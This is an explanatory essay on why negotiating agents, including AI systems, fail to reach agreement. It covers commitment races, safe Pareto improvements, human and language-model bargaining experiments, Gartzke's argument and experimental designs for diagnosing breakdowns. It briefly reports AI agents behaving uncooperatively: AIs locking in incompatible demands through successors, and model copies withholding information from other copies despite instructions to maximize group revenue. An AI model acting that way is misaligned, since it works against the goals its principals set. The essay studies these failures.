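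The list also leaves out conflicts caused by bias or miscalculation, because it assumes that agents maximize expected utility. It is therefore a guide to how conflict could arise between highly capable agents, but it is incomplete for people or current language models.

### Incompatible commitments

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute that studies conflict between AI systems, describes a higher-stakes version of the demand game. Two AIs can each build a successor that will always demand 60 percent of a contested resource. If verifying what the other has done takes time, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done the same. Making promises more credible does not prevent these *incompatible commitments*.

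Conditional commitments, which let an agent make its demand depend on what the other has committed to, may not prevent conflict. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes agents that bargain through programs, each of which can take the other's program into account. The model assumes that all commitments are credible and that there is no private information. A follow-up essay, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “equilibrium”*, explains why such agents might still clash.

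If B wants to avoid a clash with A, it could read A's program before choosing its own. But A can anticipate this and write a program that demands more from anyone who looked first, because an agent that looks is probably prepared to give in. B could instead commit, without looking, to a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash, but this gives A an incentive to demand more from programs of that kind. B also can't be sure that A will reason exactly as it does and choose a fair demand, because two agents with the same theory of rational choice can still model the situation differently or have different evidence about each other.

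In the demand game, giving way gets B at most 0.4. Committing blindly to 0.6 is better if B thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that A will ask for 0.4. If both sides think this about each other and commit to 0.6, both get nothing. The essay does not claim that clashes are inevitable, or that it is rational to risk one. How often clashes would happen depends on what advanced AIs will believe about each other, and their earlier dealings may be a poor guide if the stakes were much lower.

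*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants that can read each other's code schedule a meeting for two people. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth the reverse, slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and no meeting is worth nothing. Each assistant expects the other to insist on its own favorite slot against any program except one that never yields, so both submit programs that never yield and the meeting doesn't happen.

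### Safe Pareto improvements

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed this in 2022. For example, two sides could bargain as they otherwise would, but agree to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one if talks fail. The two assistants could keep their original programs but agree to meet in slot 3 if their choices clash. Neither agreement requires the parties to decide in advance which deal would be fair.

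DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each agent prefers to be willing to renegotiate after a clash, at least up to its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling example, this payoff is 1, the value of slot 3. These assumptions include that agents do not expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate, and that they can read each other's code exactly.

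This guarantee can be worth little. When a fixed stake can be divided in any proportion, at least one efficient outcome gives A nothing, which is also what A gets from a clash in the demand game. The guarantee matters more when a clash is worse than complete surrender, as a nuclear war might be.

A fallback can also encourage tougher demands. Suppose A and B agree that if both ask for 0.6, each will get 0.4. If each still asks for 0.6 a third of the time, each now expects 0.44 instead of 0.40. But asking for 0.6 has become safe, so both will always do it and get 0.4, no better off than before. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects agents to agree to a fallback only if doing so does not lead the other side to demand more. Agents might also insist on different fallbacks, or an early AI might make a hasty commitment that rules out every fallback.

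Sauerberg and Oesterheld deal with tougher demands by scaling all the payoffs by the same factor. They use a version of Chicken, in which two players each choose whether to dare or swerve.

| Choices | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' preferences between options stay the same and neither has a new reason to dare. The players produce these payoffs by committing to act differently after they have made their choices. If both dare, for example, they use a lottery that leads to a real collision only 5 times in 12. When one dares and the other swerves, the extra value comes from an option that one player would never choose alone, which gives the two a total of 8 to share.

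The same method can't improve the demand game, because the successful deals already use up the whole stake. Their payoffs of 0.6 and 0.4 would have to stay the same, and if a proportional change keeps those two the same, it also keeps all the others the same, including the zero from a clash.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that in such cases A and B sell an outside investor the right to any part of the stake that would otherwise go to waste. The investor would get the whole stake if both demanded 0.6, and 0.2 if both demanded 0.4. If A and B play the third equilibrium, this right is worth 0.2 on average, so selling it at that price would raise each side's expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.5. The investor would have to trust A and B not to coordinate their demands once they had been paid.

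### People who know each other's payoffs

*Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reviews a series of experiments by the economist Alvin Roth and his coauthors in which two players bargained over how to divide a set of lottery tickets. A player with 40 percent of the tickets had a 40 percent chance of winning a cash prize, and the two players' prizes could differ. If they didn't agree in time, both got nothing. Each player should want as many tickets as possible whatever the prizes are, so standard theory treats this as a game of complete information even if the players don't know each other's prizes.

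The prizes still affected how players divided the lottery tickets. Players who knew only their own prize agreed on splits close to 50–50. When both knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize tended to get more of the tickets, which brought the two players' expected winnings closer together.

In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) had two players bargain over lottery tickets, with a $20 prize for one and a $5 prize for the other. The two natural options were to split the tickets evenly or to equalize expected winnings at $4 each by giving the $5 player 80 percent. The lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* report how often the players failed to agree.

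| Who knew both prizes | Players knew who had this information | Players did not know whether the other had it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

The bottom row is the clearest test of complete information, because both players knew both prizes and each knew that the other did too. Even so, 17 percent of these negotiations failed. The rates of 26 and 33 percent are weaker evidence, because the players in those negotiations were unsure what their opponents knew.

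Roth and Schoumaker then tested whether expectations decide which split people reach. According to the slides, participants first played 15 games against a computer that they believed was a person. Its play accustomed some to an even split of the tickets and others to a split of about 20–80. They then played ten games against people from their own group, who could see their recent record. Roth and Schoumaker found that groups with different expectations reached different outcomes in the same game. A shared expectation can therefore determine the split when the payoffs alone do not. The experiment did not pair people with conflicting expectations, who would probably have failed to agree more often.

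People also turn down money when they consider an offer unfair. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum, and the other accepts the proposal or leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount. But in *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023) asked participants for the smallest share they would accept, and 56 percent named exactly half. As proposers, 30 percent tried to keep more than half. If participants were paired at random, about 17 percent of pairs would match one of these proposers with a responder who insisted on half.

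These rejections do not show that people fail to agree when nothing is hidden. Both players know how much money each split would give them, but the proposer doesn't know how much the responder cares about equality. Players can still have private information about their values when the monetary payoffs are public.

In Bochet and colleagues' main experiment, buyers and sellers bargained over three items at a time. Telling both sides all the values and costs raised the agreement rate from 57 to 81 percent for items with small gains from trade, but lowered it from 91 to 79 percent for items with large gains. After the first minute, the computer could end the bargaining at any time. People who knew that the gains were large took more risks with this deadline and disagreed more about what was fair.

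People's views of fairness also tend to favor their own side. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which participants were randomly assigned to be the plaintiff or the defendant in a legal dispute and then read extensive case materials. It concludes that self-serving judgments of fairness cause deadlock, and that these judgments come from evaluating the evidence selectively. It also reports that reducing the bias led to fewer deadlocks. An earlier experiment, *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), found that the more biased the two sides were, the longer their costly strikes lasted. The biased negotiators in these experiments were holding out for what they thought they deserved, which an observer could easily mistake for hostility.

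### Language models with full information

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten recent language models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI responded to more information about each other. Each model was instructed to maximize its own gains and mainly dealt with copies of itself. The tests covered three settings and three levels of disclosure.

| Setting | Least | Coarse | Full |
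|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | Own value or cost | Also how buyers' values and sellers' costs rank | Also everyone's exact values and costs |
| Bargaining over one item | Own value or cost | Also that a profitable price exists | Also the other side's exact value or cost |
| Trading two resources | Own values | Also which resource the other prefers | Also the other's exact values |

The auction closely resembles the demand game. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price at the same time, without talking. The program paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices, until the auction stopped at the first pair whose bid was below the asking price. The table shows how much of the possible gain some of the models achieved.

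| Model | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Full disclosure lowered the gains of nine of the ten models, all but Gemini 3.7 Flash. Buyers and sellers still paired up well enough to produce more than 99 percent of the possible gains, but they lost some of those gains by failing to agree on a price. For example, a buyer who values an item at 80 and knows that it costs the seller 40 may bid 50, while the seller, reasoning the same way, asks for 70. They then miss a trade worth 40. Such failures were especially damaging in markets where every efficient trade had a wide margin, which left more room for incompatible demands.

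In the bargaining setting, a buyer and a seller took turns proposing prices, with a limit of two, four or six messages. Erdogan and colleagues scored each result by how evenly it divided the gains. If the seller gets a share s of the gains, the score is 4 × s × (1 − s), which is 1 for an even split and 0 if one side gets everything. A failed negotiation also scores 0. With six messages, seven models averaged higher under full disclosure than under coarse disclosure, and three averaged lower. GPT-6 Sol's average rose from 0.71 to 0.83. Grok 4.7's fell the most, from 0.71 to 0.17, and GPT-5.1's fell from 0.77 to 0.57.

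A lower score can come from more unequal splits as well as from more breakdowns. If every negotiation ended in a 95–5 split, the average would be 0.19, the same as if 81 percent failed and the rest ended in even splits. The two parts of the score moved in opposite directions for the following models.

| Model and message limit | Disclosure | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Average score of those deals |
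|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, four messages | Coarse | 70% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.1, four messages | Full | 93.3% | 0.24 |
| Grok 4.7, six messages | Coarse | 80% | 0.89 |
| Grok 4.7, six messages | Full | 100% | 0.17 |

Full disclosure made these models more likely to agree, as the theory of private information predicts, but on much less equal terms. When only one offer was allowed, GPT-5.1 sellers with full information got 97.3 percent of the gains if they made the offer and 0.4 percent if they received it. This almost exactly matches the theoretical prediction for a take-it-or-leave-it offer under complete information, although many people would have refused such a deal.

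Some failures under less disclosure were mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a money-losing price in 8 of 90 negotiations with the least information and 5 of 90 with coarse information, but never with full information. The program blocked these deals and counted them as failures. In 11 of the 13 cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should reject the offer.

Results also varied in the trading game. Full disclosure raised Claude Sonnet 5's total gains from 72.1 to 85.6 percent of the maximum but lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 97.7 to 90.8 percent, as Sol's agents made more counteroffers that gained them less than the other side lost. With ten resources to trade instead of two, good exchanges were harder to find, and full disclosure helped nine of the ten models. In a test with four models, total gains came close to the maximum when a mediator was given the exact values and proposed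 trades for both sides to accept or reject.

These experiments used low reasoning effort, and the researchers did not measure how much results vary when the same model repeats the same market. But the drop in auction gains also appeared in all six tested pairings of different models.

A breakdown under full information is not good evidence of hostility. With full information, copies of Grok 4.7 reached a deal in every six-message negotiation but lost more than a third of the possible gains in the auction. If they had wanted to hurt the other side, they should have refused some deals in the negotiations too. They more likely did worse in the auction because they had to guess when bidding, whereas in bargaining they could respond to an actual offer.

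It should also be possible to reduce miscoordination with measures that would not stop a hostile agent. In the demand game, a public coin toss could suggest which side should ask for 0.6. Neither side would have to follow the toss, but each would do best to follow it if it expected the other to, so there would be no clashes. The toss would not stop an agent willing to give up 0.4 to deprive its opponent of 0.6.

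## Why observed conflicts are poor evidence of their causes

A fight that starts because each side misjudged what the other would demand can look just like one caused by a bluff or by distrust. Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that studying what set off many past conflicts is unlikely to separate these causes when the actual cause is private information, because nobody could have seen beforehand what would tip a particular dispute into war. The error term in the title is the part of an outcome that a statistical model's variables leave unexplained.

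### Gartzke's argument

Gartzke starts from Fearon's account of private information and reasons in four steps.

1. Two states fight only if at least one is unsure what the other would accept, and the other has a reason to hide it.
2. These conditions can't always lead to war. If they did, states that preferred a settlement would simply reveal what they would accept. Something else must separate the disputes that turn violent from the rest.
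3. It can't be anything both sides can observe, because they will already have adjusted their offers to it.
4. It must therefore be something that at least one side could not observe. A rational state's guesses about such things are right on average, so its mistakes follow no pattern that it could have noticed.

So an outsider who knows no more than the two sides did can't predict which disputes will end in war. Gartzke compares this to the stock market, where prices already reflect what investors know and change only in response to unexpected news.

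The argument is strongest in the take-it-or-leave-it example, where A's cost of fighting is 0.1 and B's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4. A demands 0.65 if its chance of winning is 0.5, and 0.45 if its chance is 0.3. In both cases A demands 0.15 more than its chance of winning, so B fights only if its cost is below 0.15, and the risk of a fight is 37.5 percent. Knowing the balance of power therefore doesn't help an outsider predict which disputes will end in a fight. The outsider can do no better than predict peace every time, which is right in 62.5 percent of disputes.

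A change in power affects the risk of war if A doesn't know about it. Suppose A's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and only B finds out. A still demands 0.65, and B now fights 87.5 percent of the time. Gartzke accepts that an outsider with access to both sides' secrets might predict wars. Historians sometimes gain that access later, but he warns that inferring a state's resolve from the fact that it fought would be circular.

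He also thinks case studies can't refute explanations of this kind. A crisis that has all the conditions for war but ends peacefully may belong to what he calls the "shadow sample" of wars that could have happened but did not.

### What observers can still predict

Gartzke originally thought that large samples could test the theory, because his version of the model seemed to imply that half of the crises meeting its conditions would end in war. *Testing War in the Error Term* (Coletta and Gartzke 2003) corrects this. The earlier calculation assumed that A would demand what an average B would just accept, and it ignored what a war would cost A. If fighting would cost A $20 in a dispute over $100, and B's cost is equally likely to be anything up to $50, the risk of war is 30 percent rather than 50. The risk also depends on how B's possible costs are distributed. Researchers can rarely measure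 these costs or their distribution, so they don't know what rate of war would confirm the model.

The correction also weakens Gartzke's third step, because A can adjust its demand to a factor without cancelling that factor's effect on the risk of war. The table changes one feature of the example at a time.

| Version of the example | A's demand | Risk of a fight |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with even odds | 0.65 | 37.5% |
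| A's chance of winning is 0.3 | 0.45 | 37.5% |
| A's cost is 0.2 | 0.60 | 25% |
| B's cost is between 0.05 and 0.35 | 0.625 | 25% |
| B's cost is between 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.60 | 0% |

Relative strength doesn't affect the risk because it moves A's demand and the most that B will concede by the same amount. A higher cost of fighting for A lowers the risk because A then demands less. In the last two rows, B's average cost is still 0.2, but A is less uncertain about it. An observer who knows the costs and the amount of uncertainty can therefore predict how often such disputes turn violent, though not which ones. Gartzke himself expects states that can signal credibly to fight less often.

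Commitment problems can cause war without hidden information. In the earlier preventive-war example, B attacks whenever A's later chance of winning will exceed about 0.356, so an observer who knows the numbers can predict every war. Gartzke argues that if states could foresee the settlement that will end such a war, they would agree to it at the start. But fighting can change what the sides are able to promise, for example by destroying A's ability to grow. He also suggests that A could give B the value of a deal in advance. In the example, A would have to give B the whole first-period stake plus another 1.3, but A has only the stake.

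His remaining argument is that a war no settlement could prevent would be so destructive that states would nearly always avoid it. This is a claim about how common such wars are, and the model doesn't require it, since B attacks in the example even though its losses from war would be far smaller than the value of the stake.

### How well forecasts do

Conflict forecasters are better at identifying countries at risk than at predicting when fighting will start. In 2011, researchers published forecasts of the probability of conflict in every country for each year to 2050, based on factors such as poverty, education and past conflicts. *Can We Predict Civil War?* (Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk, 2021) checked these forecasts against events up to 2018.

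| Probability that counts as predicting war | Wars predicted | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 30% | 0.6% |
| At least 30% | Nearly 70% | 3.5% |

The model missed the wars that broke out in Libya and Syria in 2011, and it often predicted correctly that a war would occur, but not when. It also forecast whether existing wars would continue, which is easier. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* reports that researchers have become much better at predicting that a conflict or a peace will continue, but that even sophisticated models still miss sudden changes.

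In 2023 PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, launched another contest, in which teams forecast deaths in armed conflicts. As of February 2025, the organizers' benchmark was ahead of every team. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) explains that this benchmark simply reuses the death counts from the previous 12 months.

New wars are hard to predict partly because of how researchers train their models. New wars are so rare that a model trained to minimize its overall error is unlikely to predict one, according to *The geometry of conflict* (2026). Some false alarms also reflect a real risk. The model in *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) gave more false alarms in northeastern Nigeria when the armed group Boko Haram retreated in 2015, but the long-term risk there remained.

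None of this contradicts Gartzke, who expected observers to be good at ruling out war in most places. His claim is about disputes where both sides are already willing to fight, and these forecasts mostly don't isolate those disputes.

Investors have also tended to underestimate the risk of war, according to *Market anticipations of conflict onsets* (Chadefaux 2017). The paper used government bond yields to estimate how likely people thought war was before conflicts between 1816 and 2007. It found that investors tended to react with surprise when war came, and that they had not improved in 200 years. But their surprise doesn't prove that they misjudged the odds. In the example, an investor who correctly puts the risk at 37.5 percent will look too optimistic before every fight. Chadefaux adds that governments may avert some of the wars people expect, so the wars that do happen are more likely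 to be unexpected.

Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions. In the contest Wilson (2026) describes in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professionals beat the ten best AI forecasters by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). These results don't show how well AI can predict which crises turn violent. If Gartzke is right, greater skill will improve those predictions less than access to the information each side is hiding.

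### Fights are not a random sample of disputes

Studying only the disputes that end in fights also distorts the picture of the parties. In the example, the Bs that fight have an average cost of 0.075, compared with 0.275 for those that settle and 0.2 for all Bs. A researcher who saw only the fights would underestimate B's average cost by more than half, and would think such opponents were much more willing to fight than they are.

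Hostile opponents are overrepresented among fights in the same way. Suppose one B in ten is hostile and fights whatever A demands. A's best demand doesn't change, because no offer would stop hostile opponents from fighting, and the others still fight 37.5 percent of the time. Hostile opponents are involved in 10 percent of disputes but 23 percent of fights.

States also choose which disputes to start. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) uses this to explain a disagreement about whether threats to defend another country work. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett identified 58 crises in which a state made such a threat, and judged that the threat succeeded in 34. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only 10 of these cases as genuine attempts at deterrence, and found at most two successes. They blamed the failures on psychological biases in the leaders who started the crises.

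Fearon offers an explanation that doesn't rely on bias. A state that expects resistance will start a crisis only if it cares a great deal about the issue, and such a state is hard to deter. Challengers who face the most credible threats therefore tend to be the most determined. Lebow and Stein had excluded many cases because they saw too little evidence that one side or the other seriously intended to fight. This left them with the crises in which threats were most credible and, on Fearon's account, most likely to fail.

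Suppose 80 of 100 potential challengers are opportunists that back down when threatened, and the other 20 are determined to attack anyway. A defensive alliance deters most of the opportunists and a few of the determined challengers from starting a crisis.

| | Without an alliance | With an alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunists that start a crisis | 80 | 10 |
| Determined challengers that start a crisis | 20 | 15 |
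| Threats that succeed | 80% | 40% |
| Attacks | 20 | 15 |

The alliance prevents five attacks, but a researcher who studied only crises would see threats failing three times as often with an alliance as without one. Huth and Russett did find that deterrence failed more often when the defender had an alliance with the threatened country. In any single crisis, a more credible threat should still deter better, which is consistent with Fearon's argument.

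Two of Fearon's cases illustrate the pattern, though he chose them for that purpose. In 1903, Germany used force to make Venezuela pay its debts, expecting no resistance from the United States. When President Theodore Roosevelt assembled a large fleet in the Caribbean, Germany accepted arbitration, even though it was doubtful he would go to war. In 1914, Serbia's mobilization was a credible sign that it would fight, but Austria had expected this before issuing its ultimatum and went ahead.

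### Statistical models built from the game

Researchers often analyze conflicts with logit or probit models, which typically assume that a factor steadily raises or steadily lowers the probability of war. Strategic behavior can violate this assumption. Signorino (1999), in *Strategic Interaction and the Statistical Analysis of International Conflict*, therefore derives the statistical model from the game that the states are assumed to be playing. When he ran ordinary logit on simulated data from such a game, the results were sometimes the opposite of the truth, as Signorino and Yilmaz (2003) point out.

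Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, apply this method to Huth and Russett's crises. An attacker decides whether to attack, and if it does, the defender decides whether to fight. Each payoff has a part that everyone can observe and a random part that only the state concerned knows. If the random parts have a standard deviation of 1, the probability that the defender fights is

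q = Φ[(defender's payoff from war − its payoff from giving in) ÷ √2]

Here Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal distribution, and the payoffs are the observable parts. The attacker takes q into account, so the probability that it attacks is

Φ[(q × W + (1 − q) × G − S) ÷ √(q² + (1 − q)² + 1)]

where W is its payoff from war, G its payoff if the defender gives in, and S its payoff from not attacking. The researcher then finds the payoffs that best fit the recorded outcomes. With W = −3, G = 2 and S = 0, the model gives:

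| Chance that the defender would fight | Chance of an attack | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 88% | 7% |
| 50% | 34% | 17% |
| 92% | 3% | 3% |

War is most likely when the defender's response is hard to predict. An ordinary logit model would miss this if it assumed that greater resolve by the defender either always raises or always lowers the probability of war.

Signorino and Tarar's model matches more than 96 percent of attackers' decisions and 93 percent of outcomes. This is weaker evidence against Gartzke's argument than it looks, because they fitted the model to a few dozen crises whose outcomes were already known, which is much easier than predicting new ones. The model also leaves out the decision to start a crisis, because they lacked the data. Like Huth and Russett, they found a puzzling link between alliances and failed deterrence, and they acknowledge that selection may explain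 it.

In *Revealing Preferences*, Lewis and Schultz (2003) use a crisis bargaining game with private information to estimate states' payoffs. Such methods can recover unobserved payoffs, but only by assuming a particular game. If the fights in the data came from a commitment problem that the game leaves out, researchers may attribute them to resolve instead.

### Experiments and deployment logs

An experimenter who gives AI agents their reservation values knows what each side is hiding. In the example, the experimenter can predict that B will fight if its cost is 0.1 but not if it is 0.2, provided the agents act on the values they are given. The experimenter can also include negotiations that settle in the data and choose which agents meet, so neither form of selection has to affect the results. Repeating the same negotiation many times shows how much of the outcome is due to chance.

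Logs from deployed agents don't automatically offer these advantages. A company can record everything its own agent wrote and still not know what the other side would have accepted. It may not even know its own customer's true limit, if the customer gave the agent a tougher one as a tactic. If the company reviews only the negotiations that led to complaints, hostile counterparties will seem more common than they are, as in the example where their share rose from 10 to 23 percent.

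Even a complete set of logs leaves out the negotiations that never began. If opportunists avoid a company whose agent has a reputation for firmness, the company's logs will mostly cover negotiations with determined counterparties, and firmness will appear to cause breakdowns. Customers may also choose a tougher agent when they expect a difficult dispute, which would make it look worse than it is.

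Companies could reduce these problems by keeping a random sample of all negotiations, including the ones that settle, and by recording each customer's real limit before talks begin. They could also assign agents to customers at random, as Anthropic did with its two models in Project Deal. This would let them compare the agents fairly, as long as counterparties decided whether to negotiate without knowing which agent they would face. Companies still wouldn't know the other side's limit unless the other side shared its records.

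## Experiments that switch each cause on and off

A company whose agents often fail to reach deals can recreate the negotiation in a laboratory and change its conditions. If breakdowns become rare once a program enforces the agents' agreements, distrust was probably part of the cause. But testing enforcement alone can't show whether verified information would have worked equally well, or whether enforcement works only when the agents also have that information. To find out, the experimenter has to vary several conditions in the same negotiation.

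### Three switches

A fuller design crosses three switches, one for each of Fearon's causes, which makes eight versions of the negotiation:

- Information: each agent's cost of fighting is either hidden from the other or verified, in which case the program shows both agents the true figures.
- Enforcement: a settlement is either unenforced, so that a side that becomes stronger can reopen it, or binding.
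- Divisibility: the stake is either lumpy, so that one side gets all of it, or divisible into shares. In the lumpy versions the agents also can't pay each other, because payments would let them divide its value.

The take-it-or-leave-it example shows what to expect. The odds are even, A's cost of fighting is 0.1, and B's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4. Suppose also that A's chance of winning rises to 90 percent after B accepts a demand, and that the agents receive nothing until then. Without enforcement, A can make a new demand at that point. Fully rational agents would fight this often:

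| | Shares, binding | Shares, unenforced | Lumpy, binding | Lumpy, unenforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs verified | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Costs hidden | 37.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without enforcement, B fights at once because fighting now always gets it more than A would leave it later. If the stake cannot be divided, the side that would get nothing does better by fighting.

Testing an enforced lottery for the lumpy stake requires a ninth version. The lottery can't be tested without enforcement, because the loser could then fight anyway. The agents should negotiate the odds themselves. If the program imposed a fair coin toss, A would make no demand that it could misjudge, so the toss could also prevent fights caused by hidden costs.

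None of Fearon's causes remains when costs are verified, agreements are binding and the agents can divide the stake. Breakdowns in this version need another explanation, and four further arms test for one:

- charge the agent its side's full cost of conflict, and remove any private reward for holding out;
- replace the opponent with a harmless program that can't attack or reopen a deal, and that accepts any terms it prefers to a breakdown;
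- give both agents a shared rule for choosing among settlements, such as the midpoint of the bargaining range, without forcing them to follow it;
- ask the agent what each side would get from each option, and correct its mistakes before it bargains.

Experimenters must verify costs before introducing the shared rule, because the rule could otherwise solve an information problem too. In Fey and Ramsay's model, parties that know the odds of winning but not each other's costs would all accept a split that matches those odds.

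### What each cause predicts

| Cause | What should reduce breakdowns | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Verified costs | Agents with low costs of fighting fight most |
| Commitment problem | Binding agreements | The side about to become weaker fights early |
| Indivisibility | Shares or an enforced lottery | Verified costs and binding agreements don't help by themselves |
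| Costs the agent doesn't bear | Charging the agent the full cost | The agent settles even though its opponent hasn't changed |
| Miscoordination | A shared rule | Demands exceed the stake even when costs are verified |
| Error | Correcting the agent's account of the payoffs | The agent also accepts deals that lose money |
| Spite | None of these changes | The agent pays to hurt even a harmless opponent |

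If bargaining breaks down less often against the harmless opponent, that rules out little except spite and error, because an opponent that accepts almost anything also removes the fear of attack, the risk of clashing demands and any need to guess what it will accept. It would be more informative if an agent that understood its payoffs and bore the full cost of fighting still fought. In the earlier button game, only 1 of 26 people attacked when the other player could not attack.

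Agents that understand their own payoffs can still fail to reach agreement. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had three copies of a Qwen model each represent a different group. One copy proposed a plan from a list of four, and the plan took effect only if all three voted for it. All three could see the payoffs, and the votes were binding. In one game, a failed vote would leave the groups with 41, 42 and 42 points. The second group's representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but vetoed the one the proposer offered, which was worth 77, 33 and 71.

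Only 6 of 60 games ended in a deal that benefited everyone, although two of the four plans in each game would have. The model had already passed a test of identifying its own best payoff and voting correctly, with at least 23 of 24 answers right. When Ali also showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number of such deals rose to 31. These breakdowns look more like a failure to anticipate a veto than hostility. A payoff check should therefore test whether the agent can predict what the other side will accept, as well as whether it knows its own payoff.

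Another way to separate inability from unwillingness is to automate part of the task. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave ten copies of a model tasks that required information held by other copies. Sending information cost nothing, and every copy had instructions to maximize the group's revenue. In one version, the program made all the requests, so the copies mainly had to decide whether to answer. In another, it answered every request, so the copies had to ask for the right information and submit their work. The table shows output as a share of what perfect play achieved.

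| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered requests well but did the rest of the task poorly, while o3 did the reverse. o3 lost nothing by withholding information, so its behavior is not clear evidence of spite. Yadav and colleagues found that a small bonus for sharing helped the models that withheld information, which fits indifference better than a strong wish to harm the others. Detailed instructions roughly doubled the output of models that had trouble with the task itself. All of these models are now well behind the best available.

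### A worked diagnosis

Suppose two companies share a computing cluster, and their agents negotiate each month over how to divide the time on it. The agents fail to agree in 30 percent of these negotiations, and the companies then waste money outbidding each other. Neither agent knows what a bidding war would cost the other company, and either company can reopen a deal later in the month. The company running the test wants to be able to detect a change that cuts the breakdown rate to 15 percent.

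With the usual standards (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect), the number of negotiations needed in each arm is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.3 − 0.15)² ≈ 118

or roughly 120. The eight versions then take 960 negotiations. Suppose they produce these breakdown rates:

| | Shares, binding | Shares, unenforced | Lumpy, binding | Lumpy, unenforced |
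|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs verified | 13% | 31% | 49% | 54% |
| Costs hidden | 14% | 30% | 50% | 52% |

The original negotiation has shares, no enforcement and hidden costs. Verifying the costs makes no difference, while making agreements binding cuts the breakdown rate by more than half, so the main cause is a commitment problem. Indivisibility can't explain the original breakdowns, because the companies could always divide the time. But the lumpy versions show that the agents respond to indivisibility when it is present, so the experiment could have detected its effect.

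Even with every switch set favorably, 13 percent of negotiations fail. A rate this low is harder to study, and detecting a halving takes about 320 negotiations per arm. Suppose the company runs that many and finds breakdown rates of 12 percent when it charges the agents the full cost, 13 percent after the payoff check, 2 percent against the harmless opponent and 5 percent with the shared rule. The remaining failures are then mostly miscoordination, so the company should make its agents' deals enforceable and agree with the other company on a default split. Replacing the agents with less aggressive ones would probably prevent fewer failures.

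The three switches, the lottery and the four other arms make eight comparisons. If none of the changes had any effect, the chance of at least one false positive would be about a third. Keeping the overall risk at 5 percent raises the required number of runs per arm from 120 to nearly 200. Running the same negotiation with and without a change can reduce that number. Ali needed only 60 pairs of games, because displaying the gains produced a deal for everyone in 26 pairs that otherwise lacked one and prevented such a deal in only one pair. The numbers and the goods should also vary between negotiations, since 120 runs of one scenario may only show how a model responds to that scenario.

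### When causes combine

Rational agents are predicted to fight every time if costs are hidden, agreements are unenforced and the stake is lumpy. Removing any one of these problems doesn't change the prediction, so a researcher who only tested removing each one separately would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

Sometimes two causes produce a fight only together, as a small first-strike advantage and moderate spite did in an earlier example. Removing either one would prevent the fight. If one researcher removed only the advantage and another removed only the spite, both could claim to have found the cause, and both would be partly right.

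A crossed design can reveal both patterns, but it needs more data. Suppose changing either of two switches alone has no effect, but changing both lowers the breakdown rate from 30 to 15 percent. Detecting this takes about 260 negotiations in each of the four combinations.

### When a switch changes something else

Switching a cause on or off may also affect more than that cause. Verifying values is meant to remove uncertainty, but it also tells each agent how much it could demand. In Erdogan and colleagues' auctions, full disclosure led sellers to ask for more above their costs, whichever model played the seller. When a buyer and a seller bargained over one item with a limit of six messages, GPT-5.1 made the last possible offer 57 percent of the time with full information, compared with 17 percent when it knew only that a profitable deal existed. It also became more likely to use that offer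 to demand a larger share than before. If disclosure prevents some breakdowns and causes others, the overall breakdown rate may not change, which would make private information look harmless even though it caused some of the breakdowns.

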